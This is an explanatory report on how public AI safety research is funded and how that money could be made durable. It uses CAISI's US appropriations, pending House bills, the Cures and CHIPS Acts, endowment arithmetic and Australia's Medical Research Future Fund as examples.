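# Durable funding mechanisms for public AI safety research

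## Why is public money for AI safety research unstable, and what would make it durable?

Public AI safety research is government-funded work on testing AI systems, understanding how they work, and keeping them reliable and under human control. Governments fund it mainly by running institutes whose own staff test the newest models, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, and by giving grants to universities, in the United States largely through the National Science Foundation (NSF). Plenty of safety research happens without public money, inside frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) and with grants from private foundations. The usual argument for public funding is that somebody outside those companies should be able to do the research and check theirs. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican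 who sponsors the main House bill on CAISI, worries that as computing costs rise, advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Most public money for AI safety research comes from annual budgets, so one election can reduce or redirect it. Proposals to make it last include longer appropriations, endowments, fees and taxes on AI developers and computing, state computing programs, voter-approved bonds, and pooled international funds. Judging these proposals requires some knowledge of budget law.

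### How federal research money becomes available

Congress handles a program in two steps, each with its own law. An authorization permits a program and names a sum for it, but provides no money. An appropriation lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually for one fiscal year. The fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends. Different committees write the two kinds of law. In the House, the Science Committee handles CAISI's authorization and the Appropriations Committee decides its funding. A program can have one without the other. CAISI has received appropriations for three years without an authorizing law of its own, and Congress often gives authorized programs less than the authorized sum, or nothing.

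The other distinction is between discretionary spending, which Congress must approve each year, and mandatory spending, such as Social Security pensions, which continues under existing law until Congress changes it. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and draws on one of NIST's discretionary accounts. Science can receive mandatory money, though it rarely does. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee staff briefing paper for a July 2026 hearing, notes that the president's request for NSF combined $4.0 billion in discretionary funds with $900 million in new mandatory money for an Antarctic research ship.

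Congress usually misses the October 1 deadline and then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly carries forward the previous year's funding levels. Congress has needed at least one in all but three fiscal years since 1977, according to *Shutdown Looms With No Clear Path for a Continuing Resolution* (2025) from FABBS, a federation of behavioral-science societies. If Congress fails to pass even a stopgap, appropriations lapse and much of the government closes. The lapse that began in October 2025 lasted 42 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025).

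### Three years at $10 million

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a mission closer to helping American industry, without needing a vote of Congress. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

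This apparent stability was unplanned. For fiscal 2025, Congress passed a full-year stopgap at 2024 levels instead of its regular spending bills, so that year's $10 million largely reflected the previous year's decision. Fiscal 2026 opened with a 42-day shutdown, and the House (397–28) and Senate (82–15) did not pass the bill covering NIST until January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year.

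That 2026 deal set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but only a maximum for CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes Congress as directing "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million of NIST's AI effort to CAISI. Read alone, the second phrase would let NIST spend nothing on CAISI and still comply. Appropriators did add a general rule against reducing any listed program without their committees' approval, but it is unclear how much that rule protects a program with no minimum.

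Fiscal 2026 also shows that NIST's main research account can grow while funding for its own laboratories falls. The administration had asked for steep cuts to science, but Congress refused and gave the account $392 million more than the year before. Of the account's total, $405 million went to projects picked by individual members of Congress. Funding for NIST's laboratory programs fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026).

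### The fiscal 2027 request and the $100 million amendment

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested a large increase, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million according to Gates and Szakal, whose starting figure is $1 million above the ceiling in the 2026 deal. The House Science Committee's staff put the new total at $27 million, apparently because they left out about $0.9 million of routine adjustments. The request would raise NIST's total AI funding from $56 million to $73 million and support 34 new positions.

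CAISI would grow while its parent agency, NIST, shrank. The same request would cut NIST's total funding from $1,847 million to $854 million, take $28 million from quantum research and $19 million from biotechnology, and end a $175 million program for small manufacturers. About $663 million of the overall cut comes from removing congressional members' one-time projects, but NIST's laboratories would also lose over $110 million. CAISI depends on NIST's buildings, administrators and neighboring researchers, so some of these cuts would affect it.

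Obernolte thinks even $28 million is far too little. His bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. At the House Science Committee's meeting on the bill on June 25, 2026, he called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. The chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, which would have lifted a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. The committee approved the bill 29–0, according to its own record, with the $20 million unchanged.

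The bill would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI but not provide it, although FedScoop's report says it would. Even if the larger amendment and then the whole bill had passed, CAISI would have gained only permission to receive $100 million, not the money itself. The vote does show goodwill toward CAISI. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase, and in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He gave recruitment as the reason, since people who can test frontier models earn much more in private companies. It is hard to hire them with money that may not arrive next spring.

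Congress has not finished the appropriation. The House Appropriations Committee passed its version 32–28 in May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). It would give NIST $1.3 billion, including $275 million for members' projects, but slightly less for the laboratories than even the president requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its bill on November 12, and its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST. Neither that summary nor NIST's table of the House bill has a separate line for CAISI, so the $28 million is still undecided.

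In the meantime, CAISI is funded at last year's level. The president signed a first stopgap on September 2, but it runs only to December 11. AAMC's *President Signs Continuing Resolution Extending FY26 Funding to December* explains that this stopgap let lawmakers put off the decision until after the midterm elections. On December 8, House Appropriations Committee Chairman Tom Cole released a second, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which would extend stopgap funding to March 19, 2027. It contains full-year bills for Congress's operations and for military construction and veterans, but not for Commerce. If it becomes law, CAISI will be funded at the 2026 rate for nearly half of fiscal 2027, and the next Congress will decide its funding for the rest of the year.

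Britain's AI Security Institute put its own budget at about £66 million a year in 2025, several times CAISI's. The government had started the institute's predecessor in 2023 with £100 million. British departments also plan further ahead because the Treasury's 2025 spending review set their day-to-day budgets through the 2028–29 financial year. But the institute is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. Parliament still approves the department's budget each year, and ministers can move money around within it.

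### What would count as durable

Money is durable, in the sense that matters here, if it keeps arriving after the people who voted for it have lost office or lost interest. Four questions help to tell whether a mechanism would manage that:

1. How long is the money promised?
2. Who can cut it, and by what vote?
3. Where does the revenue come from?
4. Who chooses the research?

CAISI's funding is committed only until September 30 of each year, or until the current stopgap expires. H.R. 9363 specifies funding amounts through 2032, which would strengthen CAISI's position in the annual budget negotiations but not replace them. The same is true of a broader draft AI bill from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which would also establish CAISI in law.

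If Congress does nothing, yearly funding stops, while mandatory funding, which a standing law provides, continues. Spending bills face the Senate filibuster, so they normally need 60 of 100 votes and some support from both parties. *2026 Appropriations Must Protect Against Further Partisan Cuts*, from the Washington think tank CBPP, argued that this requirement could well spare most programs deep cuts. It did help NIST in fiscal 2026, but it also makes it harder to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, and a stalemate leaves that funding at $10 million. The filibuster mostly protects mandatory funding. The big exception is budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bare Senate majority change mandatory programs. The executive branch can also cut funding without any vote by leaving appropriated money unspent.

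CAISI's revenue comes from general taxes and borrowing. Spending bills draw it "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated", an old formula that Cole's December text repeats, so AI testing competes with everything else the government does. Competing demands can grow suddenly. In November 2026 the administration asked Congress for $30.1 billion to modernize air traffic control and raised the request to $50.1 billion within a week, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Next to sums like that, CAISI's $17 million is easy to afford but also easy to overlook. A fee or tax reserved for safety research would take that research out of this competition, but would tie it to the fortunes and lobbying of the companies that pay.

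Who chooses the research gets less attention than the other three questions, but CAISI's record suggests it deserves more. Congress has some say. In June the House Science Committee added several tasks to H.R. 9363, including research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), standards for AI agents, and assessments of how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own. In practice, though, the administration of the day has decided what CAISI is for. Its 2027 request would pay for recognizable safety work, such as testing models for cyber, chemical and biological threats. It would also pay for speeding up the global adoption of American AI, and $5 million would go to evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

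CAISI has had a durable budget without much of a durable institution or research agenda. While its budget stayed flat, its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the job, as the Taiwanese outlet TechNews reported in July in *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The 2027 budget request, made that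 spring, had listed publishing evaluations of frontier models among the things the new money would pay for.

None of those changes required altering the $10 million. An endowment or a reserved fee could therefore provide stable funding and still pay for work its founders would not call safety research. Conversely, H.R. 9363 could secure the center's legal existence but leave it with too little money to do its job. A fixed agenda is also a doubtful goal, since the most useful safety research of 2023 may not be the most useful of 2029. It seems worth protecting something narrower, which is the ability of people with technical judgment to choose the questions, and to publish the answers even when the government funding them would rather they didn't.

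## Can a legislature commit research money for several years?

No Congress can bind a later one, so American law cannot fully protect research money from future lawmakers. But Congress can make the money harder to take away, and it has four main ways to do this. They differ mostly in what happens if lawmakers later fail to act.

### From a named sum to a standing payment

A multi-year authorization, like the one for CAISI in H.R. 9363, is the weakest of the four. It specifies sums but doesn't provide the money. Supporters can still cite those sums every spring, and opponents have to explain why they want less.

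An appropriation that stays usable for several years is stronger, because it provides actual money. An agency normally has until September 30 to commit its annual funds by signing a contract or awarding a grant, but Congress can set a later deadline. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft of the 2027 spending bill, would give the International Trade Administration $590 million, of which $102 million "shall remain available until September 30, 2028", a year longer than the rest. Congress can also make funds "available until expended", which sets no deadline, and officials call such funds "no-year" money. The extra time suits an agency that hires slowly or runs long projects, but it would not add money to a $10 million appropriation for CAISI. To pay for five years of research this way, Congress has to provide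 all the money at the start, and the whole sum then counts against one year's budget.

An advance appropriation is money that Congress approves this year for an agency to start using in a later one. Congress funds most veterans' medical care this way, so that hospitals have money on October 1 even when that year's spending bills are late. With an advance appropriation, CAISI would have had its 2026 funds when the government shut down in October 2025. Advance appropriations offer much less protection against a hostile majority. Congress used to fund public broadcasting two years ahead, partly to insulate it from politics. In 2025 the Republican majority rescinded (canceled) all of that money, using a procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster. The House's 2027 bill again provides nothing, $595 million below the yearly level before the rescission, according to the House Appropriations Committee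 Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*.

Mandatory spending, which continues by default, is the strongest device, but very little science has it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had $47.3 billion in fiscal 2024, and its mandatory funding was $150 million for research on type 1 diabetes, according to Sekar's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2024). The 2024 spending law extended even that money only to December 31 of that year. A later Congress can also cancel mandatory funding, as the House's 2027 health bill would do with nearly $1 billion of the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund.

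### The Cures Act's ten-year schedule

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 is probably the best test of a multi-year promise to American research. It passed the House 392–26 and the Senate 94–5, and it scheduled $4.796 billion for NIH over ten years, according to the Ad Hoc Group for Medical Research's *NIH Innovation Account in 21st Century Cures* (2016). The money was for four programs:

- the Precision Medicine Initiative, chiefly All of Us, which collects health data from a million or more volunteers
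- the BRAIN Initiative, which develops tools for studying brain circuits
- the Cancer Moonshot
- a small program in regenerative medicine

Congress had considered a version with mandatory funding. The bill's backers changed it to require appropriators to approve the money every year, in order to win over fiscal conservatives who opposed new mandatory funding, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported at the time. The final law created an NIH Innovation Account and set a sum for each year, but every sum still "must be appropriated each year", according to a spending plan that NIH (2025) drew up in the act's first year.

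Two features made this promise stronger than an ordinary authorization. Once appropriated, the money remained available until it was spent. It was also effectively exempt, up to the scheduled amount, from the legal limits on total discretionary spending. Under such limits, more money for one program normally means less for another, but withholding Cures money would not have freed any for other programs.

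NIH's plan gives the schedule as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Total | Cancer Moonshot | BRAIN | Precision medicine | Regenerative medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 352 | 300 | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| 2018 | 496 | 300 | 86 | 100 | 10 |
| 2019 | 711 | 400 | 115 | 186 | 10 |
| 2020 | 492 | 195 | 140 | 149 | 8 |
| 2021 | 404 | 195 | 100 | 109 | – |
| 2022 | 496 | 194 | 152 | 150 | – |
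| 2023 | 1,085 | 216 | 450 | 419 | – |
| 2024 | 407 | – | 172 | 235 | – |
| 2025 | 127 | – | 91 | 36 | – |
| 2026 | 226 | – | 195 | 31 | – |

Congress paid every one of these sums. Sekar confirms the payments for 2017 through 2024, and OpenOMB's *NIH Innovation, CURES Act*, a copy of the White House budget office's instructions for releasing the money, shows the last installment of $226 million. Any Congress in that period could have ignored the promise, so ten full payments in ten years, under three presidents and despite changes in party control of Congress, is a very good record.

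The schedule Congress set in 2016 also held spending down. The full-year stopgap for fiscal 2025 would normally have repeated the 2024 figure of $407 million, but lawmakers added a clause cutting the account to the scheduled $127 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The cut reduced funding for precision medicine and brain research.

### What the schedule did to the three large programs

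The Cancer Moonshot's Cures money ended after fiscal 2023. The National Cancer Institute's total budget then fell by $93 million, or 1.3 percent, even though its regular appropriation rose. An institute with a budget of more than $7 billion can absorb that cut. The Biden administration wanted to replace the lost money with $1.448 billion in new mandatory funding for 2025, but Congress did not provide it. NIH's total budget also fell in 2024, for the first time since 2013, because a $305 million increase in its regular funding was not enough to cover the drop in the Cures account.

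BRAIN did worse. It has two streams of money, the Cures account and a "base" in the regular budgets of ten NIH institutes. These are the amounts in millions of dollars, from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), a notice from the Society for Neuroscience:

| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
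|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

When the Cures money rose by $298 million in 2023, Congress cut the base by $238 million, so BRAIN gained only $60 million. When the Cures money fell the next year, Congress left the base unchanged, and BRAIN lost 40 percent of its budget. From 2023 to 2026 the program received $1,832 million. It would have received $1,872 million if Congress had kept the base at its 2022 level and provided no Cures money. Nobody can know whether the base would have stayed at that level without the Cures Act, but on these figures the protected money mostly replaced ordinary money until it ended.

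In spring 2026, 150 organizations asked Congress to give BRAIN $468 million in fiscal 2027, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. This equals BRAIN's base funding in 2022, before the substitution. Congress has not settled the 2027 figure because NIH, like CAISI, is running on the stopgap that the House passed 370–48, according to the Academy for Radiology & Biomedical Imaging Research's *Academy Update* (2026).

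All of Us had the steepest scheduled drop in funding, from $419 million in 2023 to $36 million in 2025. Its managers had originally expected to build up to $430 million a year, including about $160 million for the clinics and community groups that recruit volunteers and keep them enrolled. NIH anticipated the drop and planned to use the no-year wording to soften it. It would commit only $312 million of Cures money in 2023, carry $107 million forward, and still have $190 million to commit in 2025, when $36 million of new money was due. By 2026 the savings would run out, leaving $42 million. Flexible timing could postpone the drop by about two years, which helps a program keep its staff and volunteers, but a study meant to follow people for decades also needs funding to replace the Cures money.

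The BRAIN figures seem the most relevant to AI safety. If Congress gave CAISI a scheduled account on top of its regular $10 million, the regular funding would be an easy place to find savings, because a member could vote to cut it and still truthfully say that CAISI's total had gone up. A schedule protects a program better if the law also sets a minimum for the regular funding, and if the scheduled yearly amounts decline slowly or not at all.

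### The CHIPS and Science Act used both methods

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated some of its money immediately and only authorized the rest. It provided $39 billion for semiconductor factories and $11 billion for semiconductor research, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. For general science, it set rising funding targets for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science, but Congress would have to appropriate the money in later spending bills. A NIST spokesperson told FedScoop that the chip programs "received full appropriations" and that the agency would keep seeking money for programs "authorized but not fully appropriated".

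Congress missed the targets in their first year. The law authorized $22.4 billion for the three agencies in fiscal 2023, but Congress provided $19.6 billion, 12 percent less, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. NSF had the largest shortfall, at 17 percent. For 2024 the authorized total rose to $26.8 billion, but the White House, which had championed the law, requested only $21.7 billion, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Untold Story of the CHIPS and Science Act* puts the later gap at more than $8 billion.

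Funding for some research shrank while its authorization grew. The buying power of NSF's core programs, excluding a new technology directorate, fell by more than $300 million between fiscal 2021 and 2023. NIST's core laboratory programs lost nearly $100 million in 2024 because projects chosen by individual members of Congress took up part of their account, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness*. Much the same happened to the laboratories in 2026.

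Both laws named sums for several years ahead, but Congress paid only the Cures sums in full. The obvious explanation is that the Cures money was exempt from spending limits, while every increase under CHIPS had to compete with other programs. But the Cures sums were also far smaller, under $500 million in most years, and two laws are too few to separate the effects. Either way, CAISI has some reason for hope, since even $100 million is tiny beside the sums Congress failed to provide for NSF. However, $100 million would be ten times what CAISI gets now, and the CHIPS record suggests that appropriators are least willing to honor large increases.

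### How Natcast lost money that Congress had already provided

Congress had already appropriated the semiconductor research money, so it should have been safe. The CHIPS law required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center, and Biden officials had a new nonprofit, Natcast, set up to run it. They wanted an institution that would last for decades. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) quotes a former advisory committee member as saying that part of the idea was to keep it "separated from the vagaries of annual government funding".

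On January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration, the department signed a ten-year agreement worth up to $7.4 billion. On paper, it was about as firm a commitment as an agency could make. It required yearly payments, plus others when Natcast met agreed milestones. The officials also left out the usual "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government end a contract without showing that the other side failed.

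The agreement lasted seven months. In August 2025 Lutnick declared it void and handed the center to NIST, as Reuters reported in *US Commerce voids Biden's $7.4 billion semiconductor research grant deal* (2025). He argued that the agreement had never been valid, so he did not need a termination clause. The Government Corporation Control Act forbids agencies to create corporations to act for them unless Congress specifically allows it, and the Department of Commerce said that its own former officials had created one without that permission. The Justice Department agreed in a published opinion. It acknowledged that it had informally advised the Biden administration that the plan was lawful, and called the reasoning behind that advice flawed.

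Natcast laid off most of its staff. Three planned research facilities lost their funding, including one in Albany, New York, that was to receive an initial sum of up to $825 million. NIST invited new proposals of at least $10 million each and strongly recommended that applicants offer taxpayers a financial return. Two former officials told Zhang they expected the money to go to product development at private companies in exchange for equity, at the expense of riskier exploratory research. GAO found that by August 2026 the Commerce Department had canceled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion. It also found that the department still had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements for the center, and the department agreed to write one.

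Congress left this appropriation in place, but the department changed who would receive the money and what for. Providing several years' money at once protects a program from later Congresses, but it also leaves a large unspent balance under the control of whoever runs the department next. The factory grants fared better. Commerce renegotiated awards with 14 companies, in some cases taking equity, but it had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026.

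A law for an AI safety institute could close the gap that Lutnick used by naming the operator or expressly allowing the department to create one. I doubt that would be enough on its own. According to one of Zhang's sources, Natcast's projects had stalled well before August because the department's new leaders were not approving them.

### Where the AI bills stand

The pending AI bills are near the weak end of this range. The most cautious is the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would have NIST's director establish CAISI "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST would not have to create the center if Congress appropriated no money. The bill would authorize $10 million, CAISI's present budget, for fiscal 2027 only. The section creating the center would expire after six years, so for about five years CAISI would have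 a legal basis but no authorized amount.

The broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is more ambitious about money. Under the words "There are authorized to be appropriated to the Center", it would authorize $100 million for CAISI in each of fiscal 2027, 2028 and 2029, but it would not appropriate the money. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) mistakenly said the bill would "appropriate" $100 million, while FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* correctly used "authorize".

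The draft does contain some firm commitments. The Commerce secretary would have to establish the center within 60 days, with no condition about funding, and any money Congress appropriated would "remain available until expended". CAISI could then save part of a good year's budget for a bad one, as NIH planned to do for All of Us. But the draft sets no minimum appropriation, and it lacks the exemption from spending limits that set the Cures Act apart.

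The $100 million would have to cover not only research but also new transparency rules for frontier developers and a system for licensing private auditors to check them. The draft gives the center's director 27 duties, including researching the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and listing high-priority occupations for training. If Congress provided only part of the money, the director would have to choose among these duties, and those with legal deadlines would probably come first.

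The whole section would end three years after enactment. H.R. 9363 proposes a fifth as much per year but specifies amounts through 2032. According to UIDP, a group that connects universities and companies, Congress may pass only parts of the larger draft, perhaps in the annual defense bill.

A fourth bill, H.R. 6402 from Representative Kevin Kiley of California, would commit Congress to less than any of these. It would direct the National Academy of Sciences to design a grant program for AI safety research and send Congress a budget and an appropriation request within a year, according to the summary on congress.wiki. Congress would still have to create the program and fund it.

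None of the four bills would give AI safety research mandatory money from general taxes. The closest thing is a provision in the Great American AI Act that would let CAISI charge large frontier developers and the licensed auditors enough to recover its costs, and spend the proceeds "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation". The fees could support research, among other duties, so this money could keep coming through a shutdown or a budget stalemate. But the power to charge fees would expire with the rest of the section after three years.

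## Could an endowment pay for safety research from its investment returns?

Unlike an appropriation, an endowment needs money only once, because its managers invest the sum and pay for the research out of the returns. The share of the fund they spend each year is the payout rate. For the fund to keep its buying power forever, that rate cannot exceed the return after inflation and management costs.

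A perpetual fund must equal the yearly budget divided by the payout rate. At a 4 percent payout, an institute that costs $12 million a year needs a $300 million fund. CAISI's current $10 million a year would require $250 million, and the $100 million that Obernolte proposed would require $2.5 billion.

A fund that spends its capital as well as its returns can be much smaller. The formula for one that lasts a fixed number of years is:

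capital = yearly budget × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

Here r is the yearly return after inflation and n is the number of years, with each payment made at the end of the year. At 4 percent over ten years the budget is multiplied by 8.11, so $100 million a year needs about $811 million. The assumed return matters a great deal for a perpetual fund and not very much for a ten-year one:

| Return after inflation | Capital for $100 million a year, forever | Capital for $100 million a year, ten years |
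|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $4.0 billion | $875 million |
| 4% | $2.5 billion | $811 million |
| 5% | $2.0 billion | $772 million |

Four percent is somewhat optimistic for a cautious public fund. Australia's government asks its drought, disaster and housing funds to earn 2 to 3 percent above inflation, according to the Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Medical Research Future Fund Act 2015* (2024).

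### If the critical years are near

A perpetual fund spends slowly, which is a serious drawback if the years that matter most for AI safety are close. At a 4 percent return, $2.5 billion yields $100 million a year forever, but the same money could instead pay about $308 million a year for ten years, or $562 million a year for five. Only about a third of the perpetual fund's present value goes to the first ten years of research.

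It is less clear that anyone could spend the larger sums well. $308 million is about thirty times CAISI's budget, and CAISI already has trouble hiring. It is easier to buy compute quickly than to hire experts, so a fund that bought compute for outside researchers could probably spend faster than one that had to build an institute.

The forecast could also be wrong. A ten-year fund created in 2027 would be empty in 2037, and the research would go back to competing for annual appropriations. Extending the fund's life to twenty years raises its cost from $811 million to about $1.36 billion, only a little more than half the cost of a perpetual fund. Since nobody knows the timing, a twenty-year fund looks like better value than a ten-year or perpetual one. Governments already create funds that are meant to run out, such as the DisabilityCare Australia Fund, which pays out A$4 billion a year until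 it is empty.

Either kind of fund needs a lot of money at the start, and a government that runs a deficit has to borrow it. Australia's Department of Finance acknowledges that the country's investment funds add to gross debt and interest costs, but argues that their returns should outweigh those costs over the long term. If the returns don't exceed the interest, a government gains nothing financially from an endowment, but it does make a commitment that later governments will find awkward to reverse.

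### Australia's Medical Research Future Fund

In 2015 Australia's Parliament created a perpetual endowment for medical research, the Medical Research Future Fund. The government started it with A$1.0 billion left over in an older fund for hospitals. It added the rest in stages over five years, mostly with money saved by spending less on other parts of health. The largest deposit, in July 2019, was A$7.8 billion, and a final one in July 2020 brought the total to A$20 billion.

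An independent body, the Future Fund Board of Guardians, invests the capital. Ministers set a target return but cannot tell the board which assets to buy. Each year the board also sets the maximum that the government may withdraw in the next financial year. It multiplies the original A$20 billion by the target return, which is the central bank's cash rate plus about 1.75 percentage points. It then adds a tenth of any amount the fund holds above A$20 billion, or subtracts a tenth of any shortfall. Finally, it deducts running costs and can adjust the result for unusual market conditions.

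This formula ties research money to interest rates, since each percentage point on the cash rate is worth A$200 million a year. The fund returned 10.9 percent in 2020–21, but the cash rate was very low, so the maximum payout for the following year fell from A$579 million to A$455 million. The government had already planned to spend A$627.5 million and had to cover the A$172.5 million gap with an ordinary yearly appropriation, which the endowment was supposed to make unnecessary. It added another A$52 million the year after.

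When interest rates rose, the maximum rose well above what the government chose to spend, as figures from the Department of Finance show (in millions of Australian dollars):

| Financial year | Maximum withdrawal | Actual withdrawal | Balance at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 579 | 573 | 22,020 |
| 2021–22 | 455 | 455 | 21,584 |
| 2022–23 | 598 | 598 | 21,917 |
| 2023–24 | 870 | 650 | 23,076 |
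| 2024–25 | 973 | 650 | 24,483 |

The board's figure is a maximum, and the government decides in its annual budget how much to spend. The health minister then requests the money and approves the topic and terms of each grant round. An independent advisory board draws up research priorities, and the minister must consider them but does not have to act on every one. Since 2018–19 the yearly amounts have come from a ten-year investment plan that is not legally binding. The 2024 version set the amount at A$650 million a year through 2033–34.

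The Australian National Audit Office examined the grants in 2021 and judged the health department's management "largely effective". However, the department could not show how it had designed the ten-year plan, and the auditors found no direct relationship between the plan's programs and the research strategy that the law requires. The advisory board had had no minister-appointed members since March of that year. The department had correctly told senators that about 90 percent of grants followed a competition, but only 64 percent of the grant rounds were competitive. In the other rounds, the department offered grants to recipients it had picked in advance. It also had no adequate way of measuring what the research achieved. The fund's capital was safe throughout, but that did little to make the choice of research more open.

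### The dispute over unspent returns

The fund's planners had expected it to pay out about A$1 billion a year once it was full, but payments stayed at A$650 million, less than 3 percent of the balance. Universities, scientists and some members of Parliament campaigned against this "arbitrary" cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Australian medical research being 'short-changed'* (2026). Almost four in five applicants to the fund were failing to win a grant. Shane Huntington, head of the Australian Society for Medical Research, argued that low payments saved ministers from announcing cuts after a bad year for investments, and that the unspent money made the government's accounts look better.

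Both main parties have acted to limit payments to A$650 million. The conservative government tried to write the limit into law in 2021. Tim Ayres, then an opposition senator and now the science minister, called this "yet another broken promise" and said A$1 billion was feasible. The bill lapsed, but after Ayres's party won the 2022 election, it kept payments at A$650 million for several years.

The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Alternative MRFF disbursements allocated to the ten year medical research plan* (2025) projected that payments of about A$1.4 billion a year would leave the Medical Research Future Fund with A$24.1 billion after a decade. Campaigners have used that figure, but it does not account for inflation. If prices rise 2.5 percent a year, the fund would need about A$31.6 billion in 2035–36 to buy what A$24.1 billion bought in 2024–25. The Parliamentary Budget Office expects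 the fund to reach A$35.4 billion with yearly payments of A$650 million, and A$30.1 billion with payments of A$1 billion. On those projections, the campaigners were right that the government was underspending, but a fund meant to last forever could afford to pay out close to A$1 billion a year, not A$1.4 billion.

The officials who reviewed the fund's law in December 2024 recommended replacing the board's yearly maximum with a fixed payment written into the law, perhaps A$650 million at first. Ministers could change the amount after consulting the board, and Parliament could veto the change. This would end the swings caused by interest rates, but it would also remove the independent estimate that campaigners had been using to embarrass the government. The officials also described, but did not recommend, ways to close the fund, use its capital to reduce debt and pay for the grants from the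 ordinary budget. That would take new legislation.

The government agreed to increase the payments in its budget of May 12, 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *A Win for Medical Research and for Australians' Health*). Ryan, an independent MP, had led a campaign for the change. The budget added A$508.5 million over four years, and yearly payments will reach A$1 billion by 2030–31. The government held the extra money in reserve until it had finished a national research strategy, according to Hawker Britton's *2026-27 Federal Budget* (2026). Health minister Butler has since published that strategy, which he announced in *Delivering world class health and medical research for Australia*. The money includes A$210 million for national priorities such as cancer research, A$128 million toward the administrative costs of institutions that win grants, and A$127.6 million to help turn research into treatments. Butler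 named the first two recipients of that last sum, an epilepsy project and a diabetes center, and promised to choose later ones by competition.

The fund seems to have added to Australia's research spending, whereas the Cures Act money for the BRAIN Initiative mostly replaced ordinary funds. Federal support for medical research rose from A$950 million in 2016–17 to A$1.6 billion in 2021–22, and the fund's grants account for most of the increase. Its capital has survived a change of government and stood at A$25.3 billion at the end of 2025. A minister would need Parliament's agreement to use that capital for something else. But ministers kept payments hundreds of millions of dollars below the ceiling without needing a vote, and it took a public campaign to change their minds.

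An American fund for AI safety could copy the parts that worked, especially the separate investment board. It would do better to set a minimum payout as well as a maximum, and to base its payout formula on the fund's average value over several years instead of on interest rates.

### Wallsten's endowed institute

An endowment outside government would take the payout decision away from ministers. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, proposes one for a new research institute in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026). The new institute would have ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers and 20 to 30 visitors a year. It would cost about $12 million a year, supported by an irrevocable endowment of $250 million, which the donors could never take back.

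The institute would study how to govern AI, and would not test models or need access to them. Wallsten cites the example of the RAND Corporation, where analysts developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence in the 1950s. He thinks AI policy lacks a comparable set of ideas. The institute's scholars would model competition between AI developers, work out how countries could verify an agreement, and assess whether companies' safety policies change what the companies do.

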